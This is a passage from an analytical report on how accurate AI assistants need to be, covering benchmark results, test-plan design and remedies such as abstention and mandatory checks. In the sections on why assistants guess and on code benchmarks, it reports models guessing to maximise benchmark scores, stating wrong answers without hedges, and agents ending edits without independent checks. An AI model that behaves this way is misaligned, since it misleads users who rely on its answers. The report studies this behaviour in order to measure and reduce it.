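The next step is to open the origin. This exposes anything the assistant got wrong or left out, such as the exception for coated tablets, but it can't expose a mistake in the origin. For some questions, that limitation hardly matters. The official text of a law settles what the law says, and running a piece of code shows whether it works, at least on the cases tried. But the FDA's paper is a judgment about experiments, and that judgment could be wrong. To check it, the person would need another agency's own review of the evidence, or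 new experiments.

If no other source is available, people can ask the assistant about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If it agrees that ibuprofen can block aspirin and also agrees that it can't, one of those answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used this method to find mistakes that two models shared, without knowing any of the right answers. Depending on the data, it revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. The method can't reveal the rest, because a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite is consistent.

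An organization that checks answers against a particular source can estimate *s* directly. For example, specialists could identify 100 of an assistant's wrong answers, and testers could look up the same questions in an encyclopedia.

| What the encyclopedia gives | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 50 |
| The same wrong answer | 30 |
| A different wrong answer | 5 |
| No answer | 15 |

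The encyclopedia repeats 30 of the assistant's 100 errors, so *s* is 0.3, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. It can correct at most 50 of the 100, so the catch rate is at most 0.5. Those 50 are 71% of the 70 errors it doesn't repeat. If it later repeated half of the assistant's errors and still corrected 71% of the others, the catch rate would fall to 0.36.

The specialists should look for errors using primary documents or direct tests. They must not use the encyclopedia, because they would miss every mistake it shares with the assistant, and *s* would come out as zero. They should also take a random sample of answers rather than rely on user reports, since users mostly report errors that some other source has already exposed.

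The same list of errors can help the organization choose a second source. The encyclopedia leaves 50 of the 100 errors uncorrected. One candidate might correct 50 of the 100, but only 5 of those the encyclopedia leaves. If another corrects 30, including 20 that the encyclopedia leaves, it is the better addition even though it is the worse source on its own.

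## Measuring the assistant's own reliability

The last input to the calculation is the assistant's accuracy, a. Published figures rarely measure it on the kinds of questions people ask, and they can differ widely for a single model. OpenAI put the "hallucination rate" of GPT-6 Astra, roughly how often it makes things up, at 2%, while the testing company Artificial Analysis put it at 50%. Both figures can be right, because the tests used different questions and the 50% is a share of only the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

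OpenAI's figure also changed within hours of its release. Fortune (2026) reports that early versions of the launch announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI cut to 2% and later revised again. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%, and described the changes as fixes to give the best estimate of performance. With the first pair of figures, Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor, and with the second pair about a fifth as often.

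### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews comes closer to what we need because it covers a product people use, with web search on. Oumi ran the test for The New York Times, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. AI Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the procedure. Software typed each question into Google, saved the overview, and collected the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer. Then Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked whether the passages supported each claim in the overview. Oumi could run this second check only when it had retrieved every cited passage, so the detailed results for Gemini 3 cover 1,609 overviews.

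| Gemini 3 overviews | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

So 57% of the correct overviews contained something that the linked passages didn't support. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that this share rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Those figures cover only the 158 questions with usable results in both rounds, and Webb's chart gives them as shares of all 158 overviews, correct or not. As shares of the correct ones, they are about 42% and 60%. Either way, the rise is too large to be chance. But accuracy on these questions was 89% and then 94%, so they may be easier than the rest.

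### More accurate but harder to check

Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions because Oumi judged them on different parts of the overview. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained, but as fully supported only if the passages backed every claim. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. If the question was about his age, that overview would count as correct despite the wrong date.

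Longer overviews are therefore more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being supported, 64% of overviews with two claims are fully supported, but only 33% of those with five. Gemini 3's overviews had about three claims on average, and if Gemini 2's had fewer, that could explain part of the change. A better model may also answer more questions from its training and attach links that are about the subject but don't contain the answer.

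Readers probably have less difficulty finding support than Oumi's figures suggest, because HallOumi++ had access only to the linked passages. Webb acknowledges that Google may have used text from elsewhere on those pages, or sources it didn't list. Someone who opens the page might find the support a few paragraphs further down.

Opening every link doesn't always help. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One link led to a Facebook page without the date, another to a travel blog that was vague about it, and the third to a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Someone who read all three would learn at most that the year was in doubt. By contrast, when an overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organization's own list of members, which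 includes Ma, so a reader could have caught the mistake by opening that link.

A test of grounding should therefore record whether a linked page confirms the answer, contradicts it or doesn't address it. A contradiction helps the reader catch an error, but a page that doesn't address the answer doesn't help them check it. In Oumi's results, missing support was only a weak sign of error, because the passages supported about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones.

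### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson rejected the results, objecting that Oumi used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark is old and full of errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, The Deep View, 2026).

Errors in the benchmark would make AI Overviews look worse than they are. If 3% of SimpleQA's answers were wrong, a perfect assistant would score about 97%, and a score of 91% would mean a true accuracy of about 94%. Webb replies that Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, and that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other. Three points would be a third of the 9% measured error rate, so the difference could decide whether an assistant meets a 93% accuracy requirement.

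An AI judge can wrongly pass or fail an answer. Oumi had people check small samples of the judgments, including a sample of 25 accurate overviews, and they found few errors. But 25 is too few to rule out a substantial error rate, and Oumi could have settled the question with fairly little work by checking a few hundred.

The objection about realistic searches matters most here. SimpleQA's questions were hard for AI models, so AI Overviews may be more accurate on everyday searches. But each SimpleQA question has one short answer, while a question like the one about ibuprofen and aspirin needs an answer with several parts, and an overview can get the main point right and leave out the rest. So we can't tell whether 91% is too low or too high for questions like that one.

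Testing the model alone wouldn't solve this problem. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and Google says AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. The product has also changed since Oumi's second round. Artificial Analysis has tested much newer models, but without giving them web access.

### Counting faults in whole answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published far worse results in October 2025. Journalists judged more than 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sourcing in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%. At least 6% of the answers had both sourcing and accuracy problems, since the last two figures add up to 51% and only 45% of the answers had any significant issue.

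This doesn't mean that the assistants were 55% accurate or made twice as many mistakes as AI Overviews, because an answer with a missing or misleading source can still be true. Even the 20% isn't comparable with a benchmark's error rate, because the journalists judged whole answers, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, about 18% of answers will contain a mistake. A benchmark that tested those claims one at a time would show an error rate of 2%.

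The right figure for the formula depends on how people use the answer. Someone who asks for the date of an election needs one fact, but someone who forwards a summary of a court case to a colleague relies on all of it, so the rate for whole answers is the better guide in the second case. The EBU and BBC's results describe the assistants of 2025, and developers have since replaced the models. To measure how much the assistants have improved, the broadcasters would need to repeat the study with the same marking rules.

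### How often models guess

An assistant can avoid mistakes by declining to answer, and Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software. They used AI to write the questions from authoritative sources and kept the ones that were difficult for leading models. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

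The hallucination rate in this test is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and declined answers. We call this the guessing rate because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

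To convert these figures, we also need q, the share of all questions the model answers correctly. If h is the guessing rate, then:

Wrong answers per question asked = h(1 − q)

Wrong answers per answer given = h(1 − q)/(q + h(1 − q))

The second formula gives 1 − a, the error rate we need, if we treat partly correct answers as unanswered. Artificial Analysis calls q "accuracy", but q is lower than our a whenever the model declines some questions.

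Carbon's q is 58%, ten points above Argon's. We can calculate Opus 5.5's q from its net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. A net score of 48 with a guessing rate of 50% implies about 65 right and 17 wrong. Artificial Analysis reports only that GPT-6.2 Astra's q is second to Claude Fable 5.2's, so we assume it is 70%.

| | Right, per 100 questions | Guessing rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | No full answer, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 answers given |
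|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70 (assumed) | 59% | 18 | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 50% | 17 | 17 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | 5 | 37 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | 2 | 50 | 4 |

Under our assumption, about one in five of Astra's answers is wrong, roughly the same as for Opus 5.5, even though Astra's guessing rate is 59%. A model's guessing rate can rise because the model has learned more. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its guessing rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, the rate becomes 10 out of 20, or 50%, although it makes the same 10 mistakes.

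None of these is an everyday error rate, because most assistants can search the web and most people ask easier questions. The guessing rate also depends on the questions in the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15% in September, compared with 4% a month later. In between, Artificial Analysis revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

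A model that declines more questions gives fewer wrong answers, but it also sends more people to other sources. Suppose people take every question the model doesn't fully answer to a source that is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 100 questions, they end up with about 7 wrong answers if they start with Argon and 8 if they start with Carbon. If the source is wrong 30% of the time, they end up with about 17 wrong answers with Argon and 16 with Carbon. The totals are equal when the source is wrong about a fifth of the time. So as other sources get worse, the model that makes more mistakes itself can become the better choice.

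### How many questions a test needs

An assistant that makes no mistakes in a short test may still make many in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 5% for 300 questions, so testers who find no errors in 300 questions can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after n questions without a mistake is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

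If the assistant makes one mistake, testers need about 475 questions instead of 300 to conclude that its error rate is below 1%. If it makes two, they need about 630. Testers should choose the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding questions until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad assistant.

Good assistants also often fail small tests. An assistant with an error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. With 3,000 questions, it could make about 20 mistakes and still show that its rate is below 1%, so it would pass more than 90% of the time.

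The same problem arises with less demanding standards, such as the 97.1% accuracy that the assistant needed in an earlier example. An assistant that makes 25 mistakes on 1,000 questions scores 97.5%, which is above the requirement, but its true accuracy could be as low as 96.5%. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, it could make no more than about 20 mistakes.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose testers write 30 questions about medicines and ask each in ten wordings. If the errors on different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no mistakes would then show only that the error rate is below about 5%. Repeating questions is still useful because it reveals whether answers vary, as AI Overviews sometimes do between identical searches.

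### A test plan for assistants

The following plan is for an assistant that answers questions about medicines, but it would work in other fields. Testers should use the version the public gets, with its usual settings and search switched on.

| Part of the test | How to choose the questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | Draw 1,500 at random from logs, keeping people's own wording | Accuracy in ordinary use |
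| Recent events | Write 300 about warnings and approvals from the past month | Whether the assistant notices that the facts have changed |
| Obscure subjects | Write 300 about rarely used medicines | Accuracy where few pages exist, and whether the assistant declines when it should |
| Other languages | Translate 300 of the real questions into each language, and add some that native speakers wrote | Whether speakers of other languages get worse answers |
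| Wrong or missing pages | Ask 300 questions with the best page available, then with it removed, then with a false one in its place | How much the assistant's accuracy depends on the web |
| Severe errors | Draw 3,000 from questions where a wrong answer could injure someone | Whether dangerous mistakes are rare enough |

Testers should report the error rate for each part of the test separately. Suppose the assistant gets 30 of the 1,500 real questions wrong (2%) and 45 of the 300 about recent events (15%). Pooling them gives an error rate of 4.2%, which describes neither part. The 1,500 questions are a random sample that already includes recent events as often as people ask about them, so 2% is the error rate for ordinary use. The 15% applies when someone asks about a recent event, such as a drug recall they have just heard about.

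An assistant can get recent events wrong even when the correct information is on the same screen. After the wrestler Hulk Hogan died, a man in Toronto asked Google when it had happened. The AI Overview replied that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. Testers would miss this kind of mistake if they reused year-old questions without updating them.

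The fifth part of the plan measures how far a decline of the web would lower the assistant's accuracy. Developers can run this test on a stored copy of the web, so nobody has to publish falsehoods. Outsiders usually have to rely on existing pages, but Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post about winning a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's AI named him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Google says most such examples are unrealistic searches. That objection is reasonable for hot dogs but less so for a little-known supplement whose seller has written most of the pages about it.

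Measuring severe errors requires a separate sample of dangerous questions, because a random sample contains too few of them. If 5% of questions could lead to an injury, a random sample of 3,000 includes only about 150 of them. Finding no mistakes in those 150 shows only that the error rate on dangerous questions is below about 2%. Before the test, pharmacists should agree on what counts as a severe error, including omissions such as leaving out the exception for coated aspirin.

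Markers should record each answer as right, wrong, partly right or declined. They should judge everything in the answer that a person might act on, including facts that the question didn't ask for. They should also open the links and grade each page as described above.

An AI judge can do most of the marking if people check enough of its work. Suppose it marks 940 of 1,000 answers right and 60 wrong. Pharmacists recheck a random 200 of the 940 and find that 4 are wrong, which suggests about 19 wrong answers among all 940. They also recheck all 60 answers marked wrong and find that 10 are right. The assistant therefore made about 69 mistakes, and its accuracy was about 93.1%. If the pharmacists had rechecked only the answers that the judge marked wrong, they would have raised the score from 94% to 95%.

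The result applies only to the version tested. AI Overviews were more accurate after Google changed the model behind them, but a later change could make them less accurate. Testers should therefore repeat the plan whenever the developer changes the model or how it searches, with new questions about recent events each time.

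## Applying the calculation and choosing a remedy

Suppose people ask an assistant for code, a product to buy or the right dose of a medicine. By the earlier formula, the assistant's accuracy must be at least 1 − τ/(1 − c·d) in each case. We chose the tolerated error, τ, for each case. The check rate, c, and the catch rate, d, are assumptions, so we vary the doubtful ones to see which matter.

| Case | τ (chosen) | c (assumed) | d (assumed) | Accuracy required |
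|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, ordinary faults | 5% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 82.1% |
| Code, security faults | 5% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 93.9% |
| Product, good fallback sources | 10% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 85.7% |
| Product, worse fallback sources | 10% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 88.2% |
| Dose, no check | 0.1% | 0 | n/a | 99.9% |
| Dose, mandatory professional check | 0.1% | 1 | 0.98 | 95% |

### Code with ordinary faults

Programmers can check code by running it, even if every forum closes, but they may do this less than 90% of the time. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) covers 527 accounts in which scientists described a programming task they had done with AI. They mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in only 3%, and review by another person in 2%. The true share who ran the code is probably higher, because the researchers counted only what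 people wrote down. Someone who mentioned looking at a plot didn't count as having run the code that drew it. With a check rate of 0.53, the required accuracy rises from 82.1% to 91.3%.

Professional developers don't always check either. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 48% of more than 1,100 developers said they always verify AI code before adding it to a project. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents said they read every line before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code where a subtle bug appeared later.

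We can estimate the catch rate from benchmarks that researchers have re-marked. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 8,862 attempts by AI agents at programming tasks, of which 4,487 had passed the benchmarks' tests. They had an AI system write new tests from each task's instructions, and kept only tests that a known correct solution passed. Of the attempts that had passed the original tests, 1,545 (34.4%) turned out to violate the instructions. If the 4,375 attempts that failed the original tests were all faulty, those tests caught 4,375 of 5,920 faulty attempts, or 74%. The same calculation gives about 64% for *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which re-marked the work of 30 agents on another benchmark.

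Both figures are probably too high for our purpose. The new tests must also have missed some faults, and a person who runs a program once or twice checks it less thoroughly than a benchmark does. With a catch rate of 0.64 and a check rate of 0.53, the assistant must be 92.4% accurate.

The required accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 82% to 92%. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading agents 450 tasks, and their code passed hidden functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of them. Five of the six agents scored about 90%, which is enough under our original assumptions but not under the more pessimistic ones. Anyone choosing among them should therefore first find out how their own programmers check code.

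### Code with security faults

A program can do everything its owner asks and still let in an attacker. Wu and colleagues give the example of a document importer that handles ordinary files correctly but lets a specially made one write outside its folder. The owner won't discover this flaw by importing ordinary documents.

The tasks came from 150 real vulnerabilities, and the instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. On one task, another agent wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests because its code used the contents of an uploaded file without checking them.

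This is far below the required 93.9%, but it doesn't represent everyday code, because the researchers chose projects in which human programmers had already made a security mistake, and favored the harder ones. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. If the rest were secure, accuracy would be 87.9%, and at our assumed rates 9.9% of files would still have a weakness after checking, about twice the limit.

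The catch rate of 0.2 is a guess, but it hardly affects the result. If running the code exposed no security faults, the requirement would rise only from 93.9% to 95%. The choice of the limit τ matters more. A 5% limit might suit a program that one person uses offline, but a program that handles strangers' payments might need a 1% limit, which would raise the requirement to 98.8%.

### A product to buy

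People can reasonably disagree about the best headphones, so we count a recommendation as wrong if the product fails a need the shopper stated, such as working with a particular phone. The shopper can often check this on the manufacturer's page. Durability is harder to check, and many of the reviewers who discuss it earn money from sales.

The table uses a checking rate of 50% of shoppers, which may be too high. The click records described earlier suggest 10% or less for AI Overviews, although people about to spend money have more reason to check. If only 10% check, the same decline in the sources raises the required accuracy from 89.4% to 89.7%, rather than from 85.7% to 88.2%. The assistant then needs to be more accurate both before and after the decline, but the decline itself makes almost no difference.

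False alarms could matter as much as the decline. Suppose half of shoppers check, and they reject 5% of the good recommendations they check in favor of a bad product with a better review page. With the worse sources, these false alarms raise the required accuracy from 88.2% to 90.9%. A seller who plants reviews therefore raises the accuracy an assistant needs, even if the assistant ignores those reviews.

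### A dose of medicine

If nobody checks the answers, a limit of one uncorrected error per 1,000 doses requires the assistant to be 99.9% accurate. Occasional checking at home barely lowers that requirement. If people check 9% of answers and catch 80% of the mistakes in those, the assistant must still be 99.89% accurate.

If a professional checks every dose and catches 98% of errors, the required accuracy for the assistant falls to 95%. The assistant is also much easier to test, because showing at least 95% accuracy takes about 60 questions without a mistake, compared with about 3,000 for 99.9%.

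But this result depends on a nearly perfect check.

| Change to the mandatory check | Accuracy required |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| The professional catches 95% of errors | 98% |
| The professional catches 90% of errors | 99% |
| Staff skip one check in 20 | 98.6% |
| The professional's source repeats 5% of the assistant's errors | 98.6% |
| The professional changes one correct dose in 1,000 to a wrong one | 100% |

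In the last row, the professional's own mistakes equal the whole tolerated error, so even a perfect assistant only just meets the limit. The 98% catch rate is the most important assumption in this case, and a hospital or pharmacy should measure it before relying on it, for example by mixing wrong doses into a test set. If a professional catches all of about 150 wrong doses, their catch rate is at least 98%, with 95% confidence.

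### Five remedies for the same shortfall

The figures below are invented, and we ignore false alarms. Suppose an assistant gets 60 of 1,000 answers wrong. People check 40% of the answers and catch half the mistakes in them. This leaves 48 uncorrected errors, above the limit of 20.

| Remedy | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy: the assistant gets 25 wrong instead of 60 | 20 |
| Abstention: it declines 150 questions, including 40 it would have got wrong, and people use a source that is wrong 10% of the time | 31 |
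| The same abstention, but the source is wrong 30% of the time | 61 |
| Quoted evidence: people check 80% of answers and catch 80% of the mistakes in those | 22 |
| Required check: someone checks every answer and catches 90% of the mistakes | 6 |
| Restricted use: the assistant may not answer 200 hard questions, including 45 it would have got wrong, and people go without | 12 |

The required check looks best here partly because the table leaves out the work of checking 1,000 answers to find 60 mistakes. Restricted use looks good because the table counts only wrong answers and leaves out the 155 people who would have received a right answer without the restriction.

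### Making the assistant more accurate

Higher accuracy is the only one of these remedies that requires no effort from the user, and it can be easy to achieve. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents and, in one extra sentence, asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's share rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its share of working code, secure or not, barely changed. The fourth agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only about one point.

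Even with the reminder, most of the code was insecure. The agents did best on weaknesses that careful coding avoids, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They almost never prevented a program from revealing information it should withhold, because that requires thinking about who will use the program and what they should see.

Combining agents could help. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents produced working, secure code, while the best single agent did so for 25.1%. But to benefit, the user needs a security test to identify which version is safe.

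Accuracy also becomes harder to prove as it rises, and it gives people less reason to check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that extra accuracy can't help with questions that have no available answer, but concludes that models can still avoid false answers by declining to respond.

### Why assistants guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text. The researchers prove that its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if everything in the text is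 true.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. But they also compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false answers won't change this, and that the main benchmarks have to stop penalizing uncertainty.

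*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in Nature, develops the proposal that a question should come with its scoring rule. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the threshold is L/(1 + L).

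To show how accuracy scores discourage caution, they tried a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its two answers were inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But when one point was deducted for each mistake, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. Per 100 questions, the safeguard eliminated 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

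This is good evidence that accuracy scores can count against a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing those scores cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is a proof that every language model must give false answers on some inputs. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. If that preference is an important cause, new benchmarks alone won't be enough.

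### Whether models can learn when to decline

Telling models the scoring rule has had mixed results. The four models in the Nature paper declined to answer more often as the reward for declining rose. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold had little effect, since raising it from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models also declined many questions they could have answered correctly, since they got 35% to 61% right when told never to abstain. Larger models may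 do better, as the Nature results suggest, but a high abstention rate alone doesn't show that a model declines the right questions.

Other research also finds that wording matters. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model abstained 41 percentage points more often when a user insisted on a claim and the evidence was neutral. Another abstained 32 points less often after a confident earlier message from the assistant. Models also differ greatly. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about made-up species and allowed them to answer "NA". The share of these species that a model described as real ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

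A separate program can decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained one to judge a model's answers to trivia questions. The program answered 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and the error rate among those answers was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers stayed at about 4.5, while right answers rose from about 16 to 26. On a second set of questions, the program again beat the filter but did worse than declining everything. A developer who tunes such a program on one kind of question can't assume it will work on another.

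An assistant could also answer but warn that it is unsure. At present, these warnings are unreliable. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but a reader who trusted only the unhedged ones would still have been wrong 40% of the time.

### Where people go when the assistant declines

Suppose an assistant is 70% likely to be right about a question. If the person would otherwise use a source that is 90% reliable, the assistant should decline and refer them to it. If the only other source is 50% reliable, declining leaves them worse off, unless they would be safer doing nothing.

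This suggests how to set the reward for declining to answer in the Nature paper's scoring rule. If all mistakes are equally bad and the person will look elsewhere, the reward should equal the other source's chance of being right. As that source falls from 90% to 50% reliable, the confidence the assistant needs before answering should also fall from 90% to 50%. If a developer tunes an assistant while good sources exist and never adjusts it, the assistant will decline too often once those sources get worse.

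Doing nothing becomes attractive when mistakes are costly. The table gives one point for a right answer and none for doing nothing.

| What the person does | Average score if a mistake costs nothing | Average score if a mistake costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the 90% source | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Follows the 70% assistant | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Uses the 50% source | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

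When mistakes are serious and the 50% source is the only other one available, the assistant should decline if the person will then do nothing. But if more than one in five people would go to that source instead, declining does more harm on average than answering. So when it declines, the assistant needs to tell people what to do next. Someone who takes daily aspirin and has a headache can safely hold off on ibuprofen until they can ask a pharmacist, but waiting may be dangerous for someone who has missed a dose of an essential medicine.

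The other source's average reliability can also mislead us. We need to know how often it is right on the questions the assistant declines, which are likely to be obscure or recent. A forum that is 90% reliable overall may be far less reliable on these, or have no answer at all.

In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey reported by The Decoder, three in four developers said they would ask a person if they didn't trust an AI answer. Declining to answer may work well when a developer has experienced colleagues, but poorly when the developer works alone and used to ask on Stack Overflow.

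### Showing evidence that is quick to check

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that assistants show the exact passages they used, separate evidence from inference, date what they retrieve, and display conflicting sources. Their paper doesn't test these proposals. The best support comes from the maze experiments described earlier, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check.

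In our earlier cost example, users stopped making $1 checks once accuracy passed 98.75%. If a quoted passage cut the cost of a check to 10 cents, checking would be worthwhile until accuracy reached 99.875%. Quoting a passage suits the product case well because one line from the manufacturer's page can settle whether headphones work with a phone.

Quotes, like links, don't help when the page repeats the mistake or leaves out an exception, such as the one for coated aspirin. Showing conflicting sources might expose some of these errors, but models don't reliably flag conflicts themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), most models usually chose an answer when two sources disagreed, even though they had too little information to tell which was right and could have declined.

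Cosmetic signals may have no effect. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study of coding tools that highlighted the parts of the code the model had been least likely to generate, which didn't change what programmers did.

### Requiring a check

A rule can raise the check rate without making the checks effective. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a model rule requiring people who use AI to review their filings carefully and make sure that no cited case is invented. Williams points out that the signature on a filing certifies that a review took place but doesn't show whether it was effective. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

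Required checks work best when an official record can settle the question. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, and a pharmacist can look up the maximum dose on a medicine's label. But neither lookup catches everything. For example, the pharmacist can't learn from the label that a particular patient has weak kidneys.

The volume of AI output can also overwhelm the people checking it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from AI agents. Automatic checks can take over some of the work, but agents don't always run them. *Soei* (2026) examined 893 episodes in which agents edited code, and about one in four ended without an independent check after the last edit. Requiring code to pass attack tests before release would probably reduce security faults more than requiring somebody to read it.

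### Restricting the use

If an assistant can't meet the limit and nobody can check it well enough, its operator can stop it from answering certain questions. New York's court system did this for its own judges and staff by declaring general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research. It didn't need a precise error rate to do so, so restriction is practical when measurements are missing.

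Like abstention, a restriction doesn't remove people's need for an answer. Court staff have law libraries and colleagues, but many people who represent themselves have neither, so the same restriction could leave them with worse help or none. People can also ignore the restriction and use another assistant, whose errors the operator can't measure.

Narrower restrictions preserve more of an assistant's usefulness. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 53% of developers limited what their agents could access, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. A company could let an agent write internal reports but not let its code handle uploaded files until that code passes attack tests. A medicines assistant that is 97% accurate could still explain what a drug does and what the words on its label mean. If no professional is available to check the dose, the assistant should direct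 people to the dose on the label instead of calculating one.

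## Keeping the sources that assistants and checks rely on

A good assistant can also cause forums and reference sites to decline. A programmer who gets a working answer from an assistant doesn't post the question on Stack Overflow, so nobody answers it in public, and a year later neither the assistant nor anyone checking it can read that answer. If this effect is strong enough, an assistant's developer who works only on improving its accuracy will eventually make it less accurate.

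### Learning that other people can use

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everybody, such as how a programming library behaves. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as why their own program crashes. Context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, people can't fix their program if they don't understand the library.

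People often learn something useful to others while solving their own problems. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to repair their own system, but also learns something about the library that could help its other users. The engineer gains little from helping them, so the benefit to them doesn't affect how hard the engineer works.

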